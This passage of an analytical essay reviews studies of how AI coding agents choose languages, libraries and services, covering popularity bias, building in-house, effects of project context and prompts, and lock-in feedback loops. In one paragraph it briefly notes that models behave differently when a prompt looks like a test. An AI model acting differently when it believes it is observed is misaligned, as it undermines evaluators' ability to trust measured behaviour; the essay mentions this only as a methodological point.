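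Another instance of Gemini 3.7 Flash acted as judge. It read the conversation and the changed code, identified the product the agent had chosen and decided whether the session was valid. A session was invalid if the repository had effectively determined the provider already, or if the agent had not chosen a product. In the monitoring category, the judge rejected OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data about running software, unless the agent also chose a platform to receive the data. That rule suits a company interested in which vendors agents choose, but it also excludes some sessions in which the agent used no vendor, which may be the right decision for a small project.

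Armature published 5,292 sessions from 51 repositories, or 31% of the total, as valid and ready for release. It may publish some of the others later, so readers can't tell from these totals how many sessions the judge rejected. The full record of the published sessions is public, so others can check the judge's decisions.

### Web search

Codex searched the web in 94% of sessions, Cursor in about two thirds and Claude Code in about 30%. Claude Code's rate rose to about 80% for sandboxes, a fairly new kind of product that provides isolated environments for running code. When Claude Code searched, it read three times as many pages as Codex.

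Search could weaken popularity bias because it lets an agent find products released after its training and check current prices and limits. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), another company's summary of the Armature results, reports that agents regularly chose the email service Postmark over its rival Mailgun after reading that Mailgun's free plan offers only one day of retention. In those sessions, the retention limit, rather than popularity, seems to have determined the choice.

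But an agent often has candidates before it searches. Nine in ten of Codex's queries used operators that limit a search, for instance to one website, either to stay on trusted sites or to examine a particular product. Armature gives the example of a query about password resets limited to the website of Auth0, a login service. Although such a search can rule out Auth0, it can't find competitors that are new to the model.

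These rates don't show whether search changes what agents choose. The three agents also run different models under different instructions, so testing this would require running one agent on the same tasks with and without search.

### Familiar tools that agents pass over

Amplifying (2026), a company that helps makers of developer tools measure and improve how agents find and use their products, ran a similar series of tests. In the original study, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code four small starter projects and 100 prompts covering 20 kinds of tool. No prompt named a tool. Three models answered each applicable prompt three times, and the researchers reset the project after every response. Of the 2,430 responses, 2,073 had an identifiable main choice.

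Ong and Vikati present the results as what the agent installed, but some prompts asked for work ("add user authentication") and others for advice ("i need a database, what should i use"). The counts therefore mix the tools the agent chose while doing the work with the tools it recommended when asked, and these can differ widely.

GitHub Actions, which tests and releases code automatically, accounted for 94% of the choices in its category, and the payment service Stripe accounted for 91%. Yet several well-known tools were rarely or never chosen. Claude Code never chose Redux, long the standard way to manage data in React applications, in 88 responses where it could have, although it mentioned Redux 23 times. Jest, a widely used tool for testing JavaScript, accounted for 4% of the choices for testing. In the Armature sessions, agents also mentioned some tools much more often than they chose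 them. According to Pinggy, they mentioned PayPal in 139 sessions and never chose it, and they mentioned LangChain in 194 sessions and chose it in 4.

A model that simply repeated the names it had seen most often would not behave like this. A model might still favour tools prominent in recent writing, which would fit the moves to newer tools that Ong reported. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that their data can't separate a tool's quality from its frequency in training text.

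Some of the results also depended on the starter projects. Express, a very common framework for JavaScript servers, got no picks in 119 responses. Ong and Vikati find this striking, but two of the three projects in that category already had a framework that can do the same job, and the third had no server at all, so it made sense not to add Express.

The way a study counts choices can also change which product ranks first. According to Pinggy, Neon took 66% of the database choices in the Armature study. When Amplifying later tested Claude Fable 5, Neon was the main choice in none of 45 database answers, and PostgreSQL was the main choice in 53%. Neon is a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, so an agent can choose both. Armature recorded which service the agent chose, while Amplifying mostly recorded the underlying technology.

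Neither company had experts judge which tool suited each project. Armature opens its report with two sessions in which a beginner's travel app and a production application both got Neon. Neon may have been a default choice made regardless of the differences between the projects, or it may have suited both.

### How far agents share their defaults

In the Armature study, all three agents picked the same tool in only 42% of cells, which seem to be groups of sessions with the same task and conditions. For a voice feature, Claude Code chose Twilio, Codex chose OpenAI's own Realtime API and Cursor chose Vapi.

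The 42% is weak evidence against a common default, because three-way agreement is a demanding measure. If each agent independently picked the leading tool 75% of the time, all three would pick it together in 0.75³, or 42%, of cases. Ong and Vikati found that even three runs of the same Claude model, with the same prompt and project, all gave the same tool only 73% of the time. Armature also has a commercial reason to stress disagreement, since it helps products get picked and has more to sell if the agents' choices can still be influenced.

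Tim Schipper, a developer whose personal website also advertises services, compared models more carefully. *Nobody asked for it* (Schipper, 2026) describes 266 runs with 23 models in five harnesses, which are programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, that give a model its tools and instructions. Each run started in an empty folder with one of three short TypeScript tasks: a service for storing bookmarks, a converter for data files, or a library for calling an unreliable web service. The prompts left the framework, storage and testing tool open, but Schipper fixed the language because the first Gemini run had used Python.

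Schipper used a clean setup to keep personal settings out of the results, because Claude Code otherwise loaded Schipper's own email and calendar connections. Whenever an agent asked a question, it was told to choose whatever it thought best and build it. Schipper also checked the logs to see which model had answered, tried out every finished program, and identified the agent's choices from the source code instead of the agent's description of it.

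For each kind of choice, Schipper then compared every pair of runs. If one model picks option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and another picks it with probability *q*ᵢ, the expected agreement is

within the first model = Σ *p*ᵢ²
between the two models = Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ

If both models share a preference, each using one testing tool 70% of the time and a rival 30%, two runs agree 58% of the time whether or not they come from the same model. If one model instead uses the first tool 90% of the time and the other uses it 10%, two runs agree 82% of the time when they come from the same model and 18% when they come from different models.

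Schipper reports that each family of models has a recognisable set of choices. Model developers all draw heavily on the same public code, so these differences probably come partly from how each company selects its training text or does post-training. The harness may also contribute, because the Claude models ran in Claude Code and most of the GPT models in Codex, each at its own default level of reasoning.

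Most models added a familiar field that nobody had requested. The bookmark task asked for a web address, a title and optional tags, but 69 of 83 runs also stored a `createdAt` field, the date when the user saved the bookmark. Two of the newest GPT models kept to the requested fields. The extra date is useful for sorting and adds almost no overhead, so including it is hardly harmful.

Ownership accounts for some of the disagreement between agents. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave both agents the same prompts in five projects. Codex chose Statsig, which OpenAI had bought, in 27% of answers about feature flags (switches that turn part of a program on or off without a new release). Claude Code never chose it, although it mentioned Statsig in 28% of its answers. For running JavaScript, Claude Code chose Anthropic's Bun in 63% of answers and Codex chose it in 13%,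 though each agent gave only 30 answers. These gaps resemble the preference for a company's own cloud services that Catal and colleagues measured. Ong likewise points out that the gaps don't prove deliberate steering.

### Building in-house as a default

In the original Amplifying study, Claude Code built its own solution more often than it chose any single product, doing so in 252 of the 2,073 identifiable choices (12%). It built its own for 69% of the choices on feature flags and for every login system in the Python project.

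In the detailed results, custom code appears in 12 of the 20 categories but is the top pick in only three: feature flags, login systems and real-time updates. Ong's later essay, however, describes it as the top pick in 12.

"Custom" also covers more than code written from scratch. The Amplifying study counted the Python login systems as custom, although they used the libraries passlib and python-jose. Lulla and colleagues' definitions would make these systems bought, because *buying* means adopting any external library, even a free one, and *building* means writing the function without one. In much of the Amplifying data, building means doing without an outside service.

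Another weakness is that Claude Code itself extracted the choices from the responses. When the researchers checked 50 of the choices labelled custom, about 80% were labelled correctly. If that were the only kind of error, the true share of custom choices would be nearer 10% than 12%.

The comparison with Codex found higher rates of custom answers, 33% for Claude Code and 28% for Codex. But it used different categories and a stricter rule, which counted any answer containing working code as custom whatever tools its text mentioned. The higher rates are therefore not evidence that building had become more common since the first study. Ong checked all 1,470 responses by hand this time and changed the main choice in 224 (15%), which is a reason to be cautious about automatic extraction. In the Armature sessions, where the simulated user could approve a service, Pinggy reports rates of 19% for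 Claude Code and about 10% for the other two agents.

*What Fable Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) gives better evidence of a change over time because it repeats the original tests with the same prompts and projects but newer models. The table includes the figures for caching, which means storing results so that a program needn't compute them again.

| Claude model | Training data up to | Built in-house, all categories | Built in-house, caching |
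|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.8% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 13.7% | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 21.4% | 57% |

Ong and Vikati attribute the rise to ability, since a model that can write a good cache has less reason to add an existing one. This is plausible, but the newer models also learned from later text, and Anthropic may have changed their post-training. Ong and Vikati had earlier suggested that models imitate the many developers who write such things themselves, in which case building could itself be a popular habit.

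In the caching example, building was probably the better choice. Sonnet 4.5 proposed adding Redis, a separate program that stores data in memory. Fable 5 wrote a small cache inside the application, on the grounds that the project ran as a single process and had neither Redis nor a database. This meant the starter project didn't need another server. The cache would stop working well once the team ran several copies of the application, and all 16 caches Fable 5 wrote included a note about switching to Redis.

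Some other builds were responses to the test conditions. For one login system, Fable 5 wrote its own code for the service Supabase to replace later, with the explanation that Supabase needs an account and keys that only the user can create. If a real developer had been ready to open an account, the agent might have used Supabase from the start. About a third of the 163 custom builds came with the name of a product that could replace them.

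Building can also be a serious mistake. The same project was an invoicing application with a client portal, where Fable 5's most common answer was a login that keeps its data in the user's browser. Anybody can edit that data, so the login is fine for a demonstration but would not protect real invoices.

Agents sometimes rewrite code that they could reuse without installing anything. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) describes an agent, running a DeepSeek model, that wrote a function for centring data by category. For the next task, the agent read the whole function, then wrote the same logic again in a 262-line solution. The reference solution calls the existing function and is 68 lines long. The agent's solution passed all ten tests, so a score based on tests would not reflect the duplication.

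When an agent writes its own code instead of adding Redis or a feature-flag service, it chooses an option with no downloads or stars over a popular product. This is the opposite of popularity bias in tool choice, but the custom code can fit the project as badly as a tool chosen for its popularity.

### Libraries in real pull requests

Findings from real projects are different. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Five coding agents wrote the requests in 1,832 public repositories, each with more than 100 stars. The requests come from AIDev, a large public collection, as it stood in November 2025.

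The researchers counted a library as used only if the request added a line that imports it, since an import already in the file isn't evidence of the agent's choice. Separately, they looked for new entries in the files that list a project's external packages.

| Language | Requests | Import an external library | Add a dependency | Distinct external libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 38.1% | 0.1% | 2,495 |
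| Python | 7,190 | 26.6% | 2.8% | 948 |
| Go | 10,107 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 314 |
| C# | 1,983 | 37.2% | 6.1% | 231 |
| All | 26,760 | 21.8% | 1.3% | 3,988 |

Twist and Zhang contrast the 3,988 libraries with the few dozen that models used in single prompts, and suggest that project context and greater autonomy encourage broader use. A simpler explanation is that people had already chosen most of these libraries. An agent adding a test file to a Python project that uses pytest has to import pytest, whatever it would have picked for a new project. While 5,823 requests imported an external library, only 345 added a dependency, so in at least 94% of the requests that imported one, the library was normally already part of the project.

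The number of repositories also makes a wide range of libraries likely. The total is about two distinct libraries per repository. If each team had picked a couple of unusual ones, an agent that always followed the team's choices would produce a long list without any variety in its own preferences.

Even when agents use many different libraries, a few can also account for much of the use. React appears in 36% of the TypeScript and JavaScript requests that import an external library, and pytest appears in 42% of such Python requests. Neither figure is evidence of bias, since the projects may have required these libraries.

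The 2,128 new dependencies are closer to the agent's own choices. They cover 1,119 distinct libraries, which Twist and Zhang take as a sign that agents don't rely on a small preferred set. But much of this variety comes from a few requests that set up entire new projects, and the person who gave the agent its task may have named the libraries.

The 1.3% figure is uncertain. Only 9 of the 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript requests added a dependency, although developers in that community are known for using many small packages. Those 9 requests added more than ten dependencies each on average, so the method may have detected mainly newly created dependency files. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), which uses the same collection, counts 37,574 new dependencies in 33,596 agent requests. That is about 14 times as many per request, so the two studies probably define a new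 dependency differently.

If the rate really is low, caution is only one possible reason. Many pull requests are small fixes that don't need a new library. Twist and Zhang add that agents often have trouble installing packages, and an agent without network access can't install them at all.

### A fair comparison with human developers

Testing whether agents favour popular libraries more than people do requires a comparison with people who faced the same choices, ideally in the same repository, because each project brings its own libraries. *VeeReview* (2026) sampled 3,760 agent requests from AIDev and found no suitable human request in the same repository for 2,194 of them. Dropping those leaves projects where people still write much of the code, which may not be typical. The sample is also uneven across agents. A proportional tenth of the main AIDev subset would contain only 46 requests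 by Claude Code, so Twist and Zhang's results provide little evidence about the agent that Amplifying tested most.

The requests have to match in size, task and date as well. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 114,134 requests in 391 Java repositories, where the median change was 93 lines with an agent's help and 52 without. A longer change is more likely to need a library. Agent-supported requests became common in those repositories only from mid-2025, and a person writing in 2022 could not have chosen a library released in 2024.

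AIDev includes 6,618 human pull requests but not their commits, which record what each request changed. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) had to collect those commits separately before comparing human and agent pull requests. Even so, a pull request under a person's name may contain code from a model.

The most useful cases for studying popularity bias would be those where the project had no library for the job and the instructions didn't name one. To identify these cases, researchers would need the original instructions, which pull requests often don't include. They would also need experts to judge which library suited each project, because human developers may favour popular libraries too, and an agent that matched their choices would then share the bias.

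## How project context and instructions change the choice

An ordinary pull request reflects the agent's tendencies, the project's history and the user's instructions together. Experimenters can separate these influences by repeating the same task and changing only the instructions or the surrounding code.

### Ranking the languages first

Twist and colleagues repeated their five language projects with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder, adding one sentence to each request. In one version, they told the model to think step by step about which language to use and why. In another, they told it to double-check its reasoning for the choice before writing code. In the last, they told it to list the best languages in order and use the list to inform its choice.

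The table shows some of the results. The first-ranked language is the one the model had put first when the researchers asked it for recommendations in a separate session.

| Project and model | First-ranked language | Original prompt | Step by step | Double-check | List first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server, GPT-4o-mini | Go | 2% | 77% | 47% | 98% |
| Web server, Qwen | Go | 0% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
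| Trading platform, GPT-4o-mini | C++ | 0% | 88% | 66% | 100% |
| Trading platform, Qwen | C++ | 0% | 89% | 35% | 96% |
| Parallel library, GPT-4o-mini | C++ | 1% | 20% | 8% | 37% |
| Graphical application, Qwen | C# | 0% | 6% | 4% | 7% |

Under the original prompt, the language a model ranked first was the one it used most in 3 of the 10 combinations of project and model. Under the three longer prompts, this was true in 23 of 30. Most of the exceptions are mild. For the parallel library, GPT-4o-mini moved from Python to Rust, which it had ranked second. Qwen kept writing the graphical application in Dart. It had ranked Dart sixth, but it had ranked Flutter, a toolkit that uses Dart, third.

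Both models could therefore name a faster language, but they did not use that knowledge until they were prompted to consider the question. The order of writing probably matters, because a list written first becomes part of the text that determines what comes next, while a model that starts with code settles the language before it has written anything about speed. In the formula from the first section, writing the list seems to raise *a*, the weight on fit, relative to *b*.

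The researchers measured which language the models used but not whether the programs ran. A model that writes worse C++ than Python could lose part of the benefit of choosing C++.

### Changing the temperature

Raising the sampling temperature, which adds no information about the need for speed, had much less effect. GPT-4o-mini wrote the trading platform in Python in every response at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. At 1.5, Python fell to 65% of responses, but only 1% used another language, so most of the remainder probably contained no recognisable code. Qwen used Python in every response at all four temperatures.

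In the main experiment, Qwen wrote the parallel library in C++ in all 100 responses, but in the temperature experiment it mostly used Python, with C++ at 31% to 44% depending on the temperature. Temperature can't explain the difference, because Qwen's default of 0.7 lies inside the tested range. The company hosting the model may have changed something between the two runs. Small differences between prompts in this study are therefore unreliable. The trading platform result is more reliable, because Python's share was 100% in both runs and the longer prompts nearly eliminated it.

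### Models that reason before answering

Many 2026 models write out some reasoning before they answer, and there are hints that this has the same effect as the added sentence. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons this way, was the only model to choose a monolith for the florist's shop in the test by Copei and colleagues. In ProgramBench, 2026 models used Rust or Go in 45% of attempts. But the florist result comes from a single run, and the ProgramBench models had a working program and its documentation to guide them.

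Reasoning also helps only if some of it is about the choice. A model can reason at length about how to write a Flask server without considering whether Flask suits the project. Armature's 2026 agents chose differently when a simulated user first asked for a recommendation, but that user could also approve outside services, so the request alone may not explain the difference. A cleaner test would give a reasoning model the original prompt and, separately, the one that asks for a list. If it made the same choices both times, its own reasoning would already have the same effect as asking for a list.

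### What agents copy from existing code

*Precedent or Intent?* tested four agents from 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex. The researchers wrote a small task-management service with the Python framework Flask and asked each agent to add an endpoint (an address where a program answers one kind of request) that returns a single task.

The researchers studied six small design choices, each with two versions that passed the same hidden tests. For example, an agent could return a task's identifier as the number 1 or as the text "1". They ran each setting 15 times, for 5,625 trials in total.

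With no existing endpoints to copy, the four agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 trials. They returned identifiers as numbers, wrote `project_id` instead of `projectId`, named a field `completed` instead of `is_completed`, and sent the data without an outer wrapper. They also handled errors inline and used a lookup table instead of a chain of conditions. The researchers observe that each of these is the most direct option in Python and Flask. Some may also be the most common in public Flask code, so the result doesn't show whether the agents favored directness or popularity.

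The researchers then restored six endpoints, three for tasks and three for projects. When all six used the opposite of the agents' default, the agents matched them in all but one trial. However, the request told the agents to follow the existing code's conventions, without saying what those were, so this result partly reflects how well they follow instructions.

Mixed projects are more revealing. For each choice, the researchers labelled one version the alternative. In five of the six choices, agents avoided that version by default. The researchers varied how many files in one group used the alternative, while the other group used the opposite version. The table shows how often agents adopted the alternative.

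| Files using the alternative | Task endpoints | Project endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 21% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 49% | 0% |
| 3 of 3 | 96% | 4% |

When adding a task endpoint, the agents copied the other task endpoints and almost entirely disregarded equally similar code for projects. In 22 of 45 trials on identifiers, Sonnet explicitly discussed the project files' conflicting format in its transcript but still followed the task files.

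The location of the examples mattered more than their number. In one test of field names, Sonnet followed a single example in 11 of 15 trials when it was in the file that lists tasks, but in no trials when there were two examples in the other task files. This may be because listing tasks is the existing operation most like retrieving one, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

The researchers repeated part of the test in four open-source projects in Python, Go and TypeScript, this time without guidance about the choice. For error handling, agents followed the nearby code in all 945 classifiable trials that passed the tests. For the outer wrapper, they followed it in 355 of 417. In the other 62, the agent kept its default of leaving out the wrapper even though the nearby code used one. Sonnet did this in all 30 trials on the Go project.

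### Written rules and examples

To see how a user could override existing code, the researchers set all six endpoints to one version and asked for the other. They tested Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol on two of the choices. Without guidance, neither agent produced the requested version. A short code example worked in 38 of 60 trials, a written rule in 59, and both together in all 60. With the example alone, GPT-6 Sol produced the requested version every time, but Sonnet did not produce it in any of the 15 trials on identifiers.

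The written rule included a statement that it took precedence over existing code, and the example did not, so part of the rule's advantage over the example may come from that statement. The rule worked equally well in the request and in a context file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the agent's software loads at the start. In the four open-source projects, a rule in such a file raised the number of successful trials from 0 to 117 out of 120.

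A user who knows what they want can therefore get it with one sentence, at least for choices this small. None of the six choices involves a library, a database or an architecture. In each, neither option is worse than the other, so the experiment shows what changes a model's default but not whether that default was a mistake.

### Prompts that change a whole system

In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) use the term "vibe architecting" for software architecture that results from the wording of prompts instead of deliberate design. To illustrate this, they had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times, each time from a different prompt.

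| What the prompt asked for | Lines of code | Files | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to product questions from a list | 141 | 2 | A JSON file |
| Answers in a fixed format, with checks | 472 | 4 | None |
| An agent that can search, look up accounts and pass users to a person | 827 | 6 | An SQLite database |

Konrad and colleagues describe these prompts as the same task in different words, but the requested features differ, and a chatbot that looks up accounts needs more code than one that reads from a list. They present the case as an illustration, not as proof, but it does show how a short phrase can add components that the user never discussed. The request for a fixed format, for example, led to code for retrying failed answers and producing a fallback. Although much of the system changed with the requested features, all three versions used the web framework Express, which isn't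 mentioned in the prompts as the paper summarises them.

Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, had Claude Opus 4.8 make the same sixty changes, one after another, to one endpoint in two versions of a pet-clinic application. One version used Spring, a very common Java framework in which a new rule is usually a few more lines in an existing method. The other used OfficeFloor, a much rarer framework in which a new rule is usually a separate small function.

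Four conditions changed what the agent was working towards. It received the bare request, a plain request for well-structured code, an automatic quality check that could trigger a rewrite, or the full formula for a structure score. In a fifth condition, a second agent reviewed every change. With ten runs per combination, the experiment produced 6,000 changes. To compare how far the first four conditions moved each version, Sagenschneider calculated

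spread = (highest condition average − lowest condition average) / mean of the condition averages

The share of all changes that landed in the single most-changed file had a spread of 110% for Spring and 11% for OfficeFloor. With Spring, that share fell from 34% under the bare request to 12% when the agent saw the formula. Total complexity varied far less, by 7% to 20% across all ten combinations, depending on the measure, so the instructions mostly rearranged the code. A plain request for good structure raised one measure of Spring's complexity by about 6%, far less than the elevenfold growth Hussey got by demanding interfaces and base classes for tiny problems.

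For Spring under the formula, rearranging lowered the share of late checkpoints at which every test so far still passed. It fell from 27% to 3%, because the agent broke earlier rules while adding new ones correctly.

Sagenschneider created OfficeFloor and discloses the interest. A more serious problem is that the OfficeFloor project contained a standing guide telling the agent to write small functions, so the stability of the project's code may come from the guide as much as from the framework. Sagenschneider used the guide because models are trained on a great deal of Spring code and very little OfficeFloor code, and judged that the agent would otherwise fall back on Spring conventions. If so, a popular framework can shape a project even after the team has chosen a different one. The experiment did not test this, as it had no OfficeFloor runs without the guide.

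In a smaller test, *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) asked six models to build a task-management system from an empty folder, using a specification of its seven parts and the rules between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 8.42 out of 10 with the specification. Without it, Sonnet scored 5.08 and put its files in a flat structure. The lower score comes from three attempts, and the gap exaggerates the harm of having no guidance. Two of the four qualities scored were how closely the code followed the specified architecture, which the unguided agent had never seen. A flat structure may even have been a better fit for a system this small.

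Sonnet's average scores differed by only 0.17 points between specification formats, while the weaker models' scores differed by 0.83 to 2.42 points. More guidance doesn't always help. Canedo cites a study in which adding architectural constraints reduced performance by an average of 30 percentage points.

### A planned test of context files

None of these experiments tests whether a context file changes which libraries an agent installs. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues plan to test this, and published their protocol in June 2026, before collecting any data. Claude Code and Codex will each build five programs in stages, in Python and in JavaScript. At some point in every stage, the agent can either install a library or write the function itself.

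The researchers will mainly compare agents given no context file, a file that tells them to prefer existing libraries, or a file that tells them to prefer custom code. Other conditions replace the preference with a prohibition, give the agent a tool for searching package collections, or list allowed and forbidden libraries. The researchers will also check whether agents tell the user about every library they install. They plan to run one session per combination, but will first repeat 20 combinations five times each. If fewer than 80% of those 20 give the same decision every time, they will run every combination three times.

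The design has some limits for studying popularity bias. The lists of allowed and forbidden libraries come from the five most downloaded packages for each job, so the study can't show whether an agent would accept a good but obscure one. The protocol will count agents as having systematic library preferences only if the most frequent choice is the same across both tools and both languages. Python and JavaScript usually have different packages for the same job, so two agents could agree within each language and still not meet that criterion. The programs, which include a shell and a message broker, also resemble tutorials on building such things from scratch, which may make the agents more likely to write custom code.

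### Do models have only context?

In Microsoft's *Models don't have preferences, they have context* (2026), Waldek Mastykarz, who works on coding agents at the company, objects to asking models open questions and counting the answers. Mastykarz argues that a model asked for a web framework in an empty chat will probably name React, because React dominates its training text, but will name Svelte, a rival framework, in a project full of Svelte files. In Mastykarz's view, an answer that changes so easily is not a preference, and a test in an empty chat measures nothing useful. Mastykarz recommends testing models on realistic tasks in real projects.

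The post gives no data for the Svelte example, but *Precedent or Intent?* supports the general point. The agents it studied abandoned a nearly unanimous default when the existing code used the alternative. A survey of chats with no project context is therefore of little use for predicting what an agent will do in an established Svelte project.

Mastykarz goes too far in calling the empty-chat answer "noise", because noise would vary from run to run. The agents' choices without examples were the same in 359 of 360 trials, and both models in the temperature test almost always wrote the trading platform in Python. Mastykarz also attributes the React answer to the training text, which is how popularity bias would arise. Popularity bias is a tendency in choices, so a model can have it without having an opinion.

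The post's other evidence is weaker. Mastykarz cites a finding that formatting alone can change a model's score on a multiple-choice exam by about 5%, but a shift of that size would not overturn a choice that appears in nearly every response. A better objection is that models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. That is a reason to write prompts as developers would, and it applies equally to artificial projects.

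The argument is least convincing for new projects. A developer who opens an empty folder and types one sentence gives the model hardly more context than a researcher does in an empty chat, and this is also when the model chooses the language, database and architecture. Some products add their own context. Konrad and colleagues report that the app builders Bolt.new, Lovable and v0 all start from React, TypeScript and the styling tool Tailwind. An empty-chat test would miss that influence, as Mastykarz would expect, but the user still gets a common default that has little to do with the project.

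Not every user can supply the missing context. *Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on two systems built mainly by prompting, found that vague prompts often produced code that was correct in its parts but structurally incomplete. The developers had to check by hand that the software kept different customers' data apart, and they had the knowledge to do so. An office manager who asks for a room-booking tool may not know that the number of users or the lack of operations staff affects the architecture, and so won't mention either. The model gets this information only if it asks for it.

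### When context entrenches a poor choice

In an existing project, following the choices already made in the code is usually right. Adding a second database or style of error handling makes a program harder to maintain, and the effort of switching affects how well an option fits the project. But code rarely shows why somebody made a choice, so an agent that copies it can't distinguish a considered decision from a default that another agent picked.

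Suppose the booking team accepts the four services from the first section. When the team later asks for a catering feature, the agent adds a fifth service to match the existing four. This follows the project's conventions, so a test of whether agents respect context would count it as a success. Catal and colleagues saw a similar effect within a single project, when Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept using Google's cloud after using it in the first file.

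Agents also have difficulty because they receive one request at a time. In a hypothetical project, merging the services would take three days, and keeping them separate would add half a day to every new feature. For any single feature, keeping them separate looks sensible because half a day is less than three days. But the delays add up to three days after six features and 30 days after sixty. Human developers can make the same mistake, but they may remember the earlier delays, while an agent that starts each session afresh has only the information recorded in the project.

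A context file can make recommendations better or worse, because an agent will follow a rule written for an old release as faithfully as a good one. Both *Precedent or Intent?* and Konrad and colleagues recommend recording the reasons for decisions as well as the decisions. If the booking team had written "separate services, because we expect thousands of customers by next year", an agent could notice that the tool still has 200 users and suggest merging the services. The experiments so far tested rules that state a priority, so it is still unknown whether agents would use a recorded reason this way.

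## Whether AI makes popular technologies more popular

Code that an agent writes today may become training text for a later model. If the agent used a popular library, that library will appear slightly more often in the training text than it otherwise would, and the later model may use it more often as a result.

The argument is that models handle popular tools better because more public text exists about them, so developers who work with AI choose those tools and publish code and tutorials that add to the text. vale.rocks' *AI is Stifling Tech Adoption* (2025) describes the same loop for a new framework, where poor AI support puts developers off, so few people write about the framework and the next model also knows little about it.

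The feedback loop can continue without a biased model. Good AI support is a practical benefit that counts towards a tool's fit for a project, so a model could judge every project correctly and still sustain the loop by recommending the tools that models use well in code. Popularity bias would strengthen the loop.

The essay also reports a small test from February 2025, in which four chatbots each received the same open-ended request for a web app three times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT 4o used React and Tailwind every time, Gemini 2.0 Flash always wrote plain web code, and DeepSeek-V3 varied. Twelve answers from old models prove little. The design of the products may also explain the choice, as with the app builders that start from React. Claude and ChatGPT can both display a React app beside the conversation, and a leaked copy of Claude's instructions for that feature names React and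 Tailwind.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur analysed loops of this kind in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In Arthur's model, two technologies compete, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each takes the technology that is worth more to them at that moment:

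worth = merit for this adopter + *r* × number of earlier adopters

Here *r* is the support that each earlier adopter adds, for instance through bug reports and tutorials.

Suppose an older and a newer web framework compete. For half of all teams, the older one has a merit of 10 and the newer one 8. For the other half, the older one has a merit of 4 and the newer one 10. The newer framework is better on average, with a merit of 9 against 7. Let *r* be 1, and let teams keep to their favourite in a tie.

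At first each team picks its favourite, so the older framework's lead rises or falls by one at random. Once that lead reaches 7, the extra support outweighs the six-point preference of the teams that favour the newer framework, and every later team picks the older one. The newer framework wins in the same way if it gets 3 ahead. From an even start, the chance that the older framework gets 7 ahead before it falls 3 behind, and so wins by luck despite being worse, is 3 / (3 + 7), or 30%.

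A head start makes this much more likely. The table shows the older framework's chance of winning for different head starts and values of *r*.

| Head start | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 30% | 33% |
| 3 adopters | 44% | 60% | 83% |
| 6 adopters | 61% | 90% | 100% |

AI could raise or lower *r*. If models write good code only for tools with a lot of public text, each adopter's published code becomes more valuable to the next team, and *r* rises. If agents can learn any tool by reading its documentation, earlier adopters matter less, and *r* falls.

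Two of the model's assumptions may make lock-in look more likely than it is. The first is that support grows without limit, whereas the benefits of popularity probably level off. If support could never exceed 5 points in the example, the teams that favour the newer framework by 6 points would always choose it. The second is that adopters never switch, although agents are making it much easier to move a program from one framework to another.

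### Models that learn from their own choices

The choice formula from the first section gives another view of the loop. Suppose that models make all the choices, and that their choices in one round set the popularity of each option in the next. For two options, the formula becomes

log odds in the next round = *a* × difference in fit + *b* × log odds in this round

Suppose *a* is 1, the better option leads by one point of fit, and its rival starts out 20 times as popular, so the better option begins with about 5% of choices. If *b* is 0.5, its share rises to 38% after one round and 68% after two, then settles at 88%. If *b* is 1.5, its share falls to 3% after one round and 1% after two.

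If *b* is below 1, the better option overtakes its rival however far behind it starts, but if *b* is above 1, a large enough lead can lock in the worse option. A small popularity bias therefore harms the users who get bad advice but need not produce a runaway loop.

*b* could in principle exceed 1, because a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text has a *b* of 1, and tuning it on the ratings of people who prefer familiar text would raise that value. But nobody has measured *b* for real technology choices. Real shares would also change more slowly than calculated, because the calculation leaves out what people still write and choose for themselves, and because old text remains available.

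### How well models write rare languages

*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, tested whether models handle popular tools better. The title refers to a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about those who have being given more. The researchers asked five models to solve 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises with an automatic judge. Each model wrote a solution to every problem in nine programming languages, and the researchers submitted each of the 135,495 programs once.

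The table shows the share of problems that two of the models solved. The second column gives the number of GitHub repositories with more than 100 stars in each language, as a measure of its popularity.

| Language | Repositories | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8% | 67.9% |
| JavaScript | 172,000 | 75.7% | 64.5% |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.4% | 68.7% |
| C++ | 85,000 | 78.8% | 68.7% |
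| Go | 45,000 | 76.8% | 50.2% |
| C | 42,000 | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2% | 51.8% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3% | 1.3% |
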